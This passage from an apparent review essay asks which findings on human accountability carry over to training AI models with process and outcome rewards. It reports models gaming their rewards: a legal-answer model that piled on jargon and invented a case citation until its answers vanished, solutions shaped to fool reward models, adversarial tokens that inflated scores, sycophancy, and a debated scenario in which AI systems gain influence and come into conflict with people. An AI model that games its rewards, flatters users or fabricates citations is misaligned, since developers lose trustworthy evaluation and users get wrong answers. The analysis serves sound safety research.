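A good process scorer can therefore pick better answers and help early in training. But the benefit comes from the scorer's accuracy, and it can disappear once a model adapts to the scorer's mistakes.

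### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

The gap between looking careful and being right is easiest to see when the reward measures only appearance. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was correct. The reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 during training.

They also tracked a "true reward", which was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. It understates the damage because a model that guesses and a model that never answers both score about zero, so it stayed close to zero throughout. On 320 test questions, the untrained model answered 50 per cent correctly and 40 per cent incorrectly, and gave no usable answer to the rest, for an average reward of 0.10. The trained model answered 7 per cent correctly and 4 per cent incorrectly,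 and gave no answer to the other 89 per cent, for an average of about 0.03.

The answers went missing largely because of a length limit. The instructions told the model to put its answer at the end, and the researchers cut off every response at 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words. But the reward kept increasing up to about 308 words, and as responses grew, the answer no longer fitted within the limit. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer, but a test with a higher limit would show this. When the model did answer, it got 66 per cent right, up from 56 per cent, though this is based on only about 35 questions.

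This was one training run with a deliberately poor reward, so it doesn't show how often developers' real rewards fail. It does support the bug experiment's warning that rewarding informative explanations doesn't necessarily improve judgment. That warning applies to trained models too, because it depends only on what the evaluator measures.

### Conforming to a known evaluator

People who know an audience's views shift towards those views, as Tetlock and colleagues found with political opinions. Part of this effect carries over to trained models because it requires only a listener who rewards agreement and a speaker whose answers respond to the reward.

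*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes how this could happen in training. Suppose human raters struggle to distinguish an uncomfortable truth from a pleasant mistake. A reward model trained on their choices will give too much weight to pleasing the user, and training on its scores will produce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The example is theoretical, but other researchers have documented sycophancy in real models.

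The two training runs by Tiwari and colleagues show a model conforming to its evaluator's standards, if not its opinions. The same model, trained on the same problems, learned to write elaborate but mistaken solutions when Skywork was the evaluator and an empty promise when Qwen was.

The limits on human conformity don't carry over to trained models. Tetlock's subjects changed their answers only modestly, and partly because they were persuaded. Training can change a model's answers without persuasion, and without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, nothing built into it keeps the change small.

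### What repeated rewards reveal about an unknown evaluator

When Tetlock's subjects didn't know their partner's views, they thought of objections in advance. But a model is usually said to learn its evaluator's views quickly from repeated rewards, so keeping the evaluator secret may not have the same effect.

This reply is largely correct for a single, stable evaluator. Suppose a rater prefers one of two styles 60 per cent of the time. Someone who sees ten comparisons and adopts the style that won more often will pick the wrong one about 27 per cent of the time. After 1,000 comparisons, which a training run can easily supply, the chance of a mistake is negligible. But a model can't learn from rewards how a rater would judge a kind of answer it never tries, and the rater's preference has to stay the same for long enough to affect many updates.

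Using varied evaluators protects against gaming of their individual biases, but not of the biases they share. Suppose half the raters give liberal answers a point and take one away from conservative answers, and the other half do the opposite. An answer slanted either way then scores zero on average. But if all the raters add half a point for a confident tone, sounding confident still raises the score every time. If a request reveals who will judge the answer, the model can also learn to suit each rater separately.

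Tiwari and colleagues found that the reward models they tested had different weaknesses. When they inserted a false assumption into a solution, the Qwen model's score fell by 0.78 on average and the larger Skywork model's by only 0.15. They suggest combining reward models with complementary strengths, but they didn't test whether a combination would remain reliable during training.

Even if varied evaluators prevent flattery, they won't necessarily produce self-criticism. A model learns to criticise itself only if self-criticism, or something that looks like it, is rewarded. In the video-editing study, the model trained only on outcomes explicitly corrected itself in 19 per cent of turns. The model trained with a fixed process reward did so in 25 per cent, but performed worse on three of the four tasks. The model whose process reward was faded out did so in 36 per cent and performed best.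 Zhao and colleagues counted phrases that signal a correction, but didn't check whether the corrections were right.

The finding that people become self-critical when they face an unknown evaluator therefore does not carry over to training with one stable scorer. It may still carry over to training with varied scorers, or to a finished model whose instructions say that a stranger will question it.

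### Task dependence and noise

Process accountability helped people when the cues in a task had additive effects, but not when the cues interacted. De Langhe and colleagues attribute this difference to how people remember past cases. That explanation gives no reason to expect the same pattern in models.

The benefit of process rewards also depends on the task, but apparently for a different reason. An outcome reward gives every turn in an attempt the same credit. If a successful edit includes ten useless turns, training reinforces those too. Zhao and colleagues had a model label each turn in the untrained model's attempts as good, neutral or bad. In the three shorter tasks, good turns outnumbered bad ones by more than three to one. In Fine Cut, only 17 per cent were good and 36 per cent were bad, so a single score for the whole attempt was a poor measure of any one turn. This may explain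 why process rewards helped more on Fine Cut, though with only four tasks, other differences between them could also explain it.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates attributed the noisier judgments under outcome accountability to pressure without guidance. A training update involves no such pressure, so by their explanation the finding doesn't carry over to trained models. Uneven credit also adds noise to training, but it makes learning less efficient and doesn't necessarily make the trained model erratic. Outcome-only training improved performance on all four editing tasks, and the resulting model almost always finished its work.

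More detailed guidance doesn't always help either. In another version of the experiment, the model learned to imitate, word by word, a copy of itself that could see suggestions for each turn, and its overall score fell from 0.284 to 0.044.

Uesato and colleagues offer a more useful rule, which is to use outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success and process feedback for the rest. But developers will also find it hardest to notice a model gaming its process reward on tasks without a reliable measure of success.

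### Deterrence by audit

People in the chip-drawing experiment made fewer false claims when a computer kept a record, apparently because they wanted to look honest. An audit during training changes the model only if it changes the reward, so it can't rely on a wish to look honest.

Suppose a trick earns 1 point and an honest attempt at a hard problem averages 0.2. Auditors catch one trick in ten and cancel its reward. The trick still averages 0.9, so training keeps reinforcing it. For honest attempts to score higher on average, the auditors would also have to deduct more than 7 points for each trick they catch.

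The audit also has to check the right thing. Sahoo and Shenk counted a case name in their trained model's responses as plausible if each party's name had at least three letters. All 12 passed, including *Boxx v. Long*, which appeared five times. Checking names against a database of cases would remove the reward for invented ones, but real cases irrelevant to the question would still pass.

The researchers had also designed a separate score to flag responses that merely looked lawyerly. But it mostly measured length, which the reward already encouraged, so after training nearly every response scored close to the maximum. An audit that relies on the same features as the reward will fail when the reward does.

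Reward models need audits too, and a model that passes one test may still fail another. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On new problems, the tokens found for the smaller Skywork model raised its average score from 0.305 to 0.924, while those found for Qwen's model lowered its average from 0.287 to 0.245. A developer who relied on this test would have trusted Qwen's model, but it later gave a perfect score to a sentence with no mathematics in it.

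A finished model that reads about an auditor in its prompt is closer to a person's position. Mentioning an auditor seemed to reduce cheating in the coding tasks described earlier, but the difference could have been chance, so it is still unclear whether this deters finished models.

### Measured and unmeasured work

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed how incentives affect workers who have several tasks. When an employer rewards the tasks she can measure, workers shift effort away from the ones she can't. A stronger incentive can therefore produce worse work overall, and a weak one or a flat wage may be better.

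Consider a teacher who divides ten hours between basic skills, which a test measures, and curiosity, which it doesn't. If x and y are the hours she spends on each, the value to her pupils is √x + √y, because extra hours on the same thing help less and less. She cares about her pupils but also receives a bonus for test results, so she chooses her hours to maximize

(1 + bonus) × √x + √y.

| Bonus | Hours on basic skills | Hours on curiosity | Value to pupils |
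|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 3.72 |

Test results improve with every increase in the teacher's bonus, but the pupils are worse off. She never lies or breaks a rule, so a dislike of lying wouldn't restrain her.

This harm assumes that she would work ten hours with or without the bonus. If she would work only six hours without it, split equally, the value to pupils would be 3.46. A bonus of 1 that persuaded her to work ten hours would raise it to 4.24, despite the distortion. A shift in effort therefore shows that the bonus has distorted her work, but not that her pupils would be better off without it.

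Wang and Huang apply this analysis to models. A response has several qualities, the reward covers only some of them, and the model has a limited budget, such as the amount of text it can write. A number λ, between 0 and 1, represents how far the reward drives the model's behaviour in place of the designer's own aims. If a quality has weight w in the designer's aims and weight r in the reward, the model gives it a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w. For an unmeasured quality, r is 0, so the weight is only (1 − λ)w. Dividing the model's weight for each quality by w gives their distortion index.

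The teacher fits this scheme. With λ at one half and r and w both equal to 1, the index is 1 for basic skills and 0.5 for curiosity, and she spends 8 hours on basic skills and 2 on curiosity. Wang and Huang prove that, compared with the best possible allocation, unmeasured qualities never get more effort and the designer ends up worse off. They conclude that reward hacking is a structural feature of training, not a fault that developers can fix.

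The proof does not fully support that conclusion. It assumes that the reward has some influence beyond the designer's aims. It also compares the trained model with an ideal one, not with the untrained model, so a response can fall short of the ideal and still be much better than before training.

They also wrongly claim that a measured quality gets too much effort only if its index is above 1. The teacher's index for basic skills is exactly 1, yet she spends 8 hours on them when 5 would be best, because she has to spend the hours she takes from curiosity on something else. The index can still show which qualities training is likely to neglect most.

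Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as models use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950. If developers' spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of qualities they check falls towards zero. This counts every interaction as equally important, though, and a single test of the finished product may detect failures in many of them.

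Two of the training experiments fit the basic prediction well. The legal model was limited to 256 tokens and rewarded for length, which crowded out the answer, which was not rewarded. The video editor used up its budget on inspections that were rewarded and often did not finish. In both cases, measured and unmeasured work competed for the same limited space. An unmeasured quality that takes up none of that space might survive training intact, because no update would reduce it.

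### How far economic theory applies to AI

Holmström and Milgrom's result belongs to principal–agent theory, the study of what happens when a principal delegates work to an agent she can't fully monitor. The agent's gain from this imperfect monitoring is called an agency rent. These rents are modest in most models in this literature, and economists disagree with some AI researchers about what that implies.

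Robin Hanson, an economist, argues that the principal–agent literature is strong evidence against predictions that AI agents will ruin the people they work for. He had in mind a scenario by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, in which AI systems gradually gain influence by doing well on imperfect measures. Christiano replied that his scenario requires only ordinary rents. The greatest harm would come later, if AI systems used their accumulated wealth and influence in a conflict with people. Principal–agent models don't cover that stage, so they aren't evidence about it either way.

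Nearly all these models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. This is a more serious limitation for studying gaming, because the models leave out any trick she hasn't thought of. Daniel Garrett, a microeconomist, has made the same point and warned that the literature doesn't rule out perverse outcomes. Economists can add an unforeseen action to a model, but the harm then follows directly from that assumption, and a developer can't use the model to find out whether her own reward has such a gap.

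Economic theory also rarely covers agents more capable than their principals, and small changes in its assumptions can reverse its conclusions. The modest rents in existing economic models are therefore weak evidence that trained models will game only modestly. The claim that effort shifts towards what the evaluator measures is more reliable, because it assumes only that behaviour responds to reward and that different kinds of work compete for limited resources. The theory can help developers predict which qualities will suffer, but they need experiments to find out how much.

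### Verdicts on each finding

The table applies the test to each finding. Where a finding has more than one basis, the verdict is split.

| Finding about people | Basis | Verdict for models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process accountability improves the use of information | Attention when expecting questions | Fails; a skilled scorer can help for a different reason | Better selection in Lightman and colleagues; gaming in training in Tiwari and colleagues |
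| Explanations can please raters without reflecting better judgment | What the rater can observe | Carries over | Reward rose while accuracy collapsed in Sahoo and Shenk; one run |
| People conform to a known evaluator | Reward for agreement; limited by low stakes and human restraint | Direction carries over; limits do not | Two reward models produced two kinds of gaming in Tiwari and colleagues |
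| People criticise their own views before an unknown evaluator | Not knowing which objections will come | Fails with one stable scorer; open with varied scorers and for finished models | Mostly argument; more visible self-correction in Zhao and colleagues, of unknown quality |
| Process accountability helps when cues add up but not when they interact | Memory for similar cases | Fails; benefits depend on the task in other ways | Largest gain on the longest task in Zhao and colleagues |
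| Outcome accountability makes judgments noisier | Pressure without guidance | Fails; uneven credit is a separate source of noise | Outcome-only training improved all four tasks in Zhao and colleagues |
| Being recorded deters cheating | Wanting to look honest | Fails in training unless the audit changes the reward; open for finished models | Weak citation check in Sahoo and Shenk; inconclusive auditor prompt in Ozer and Nti |
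| Rewards for measured work draw effort from unmeasured work | What the evaluator can measure, and limited resources | Carries over where the two compete | Theory in Wang and Huang; crowding out in Sahoo and Shenk and Zhao and colleagues |
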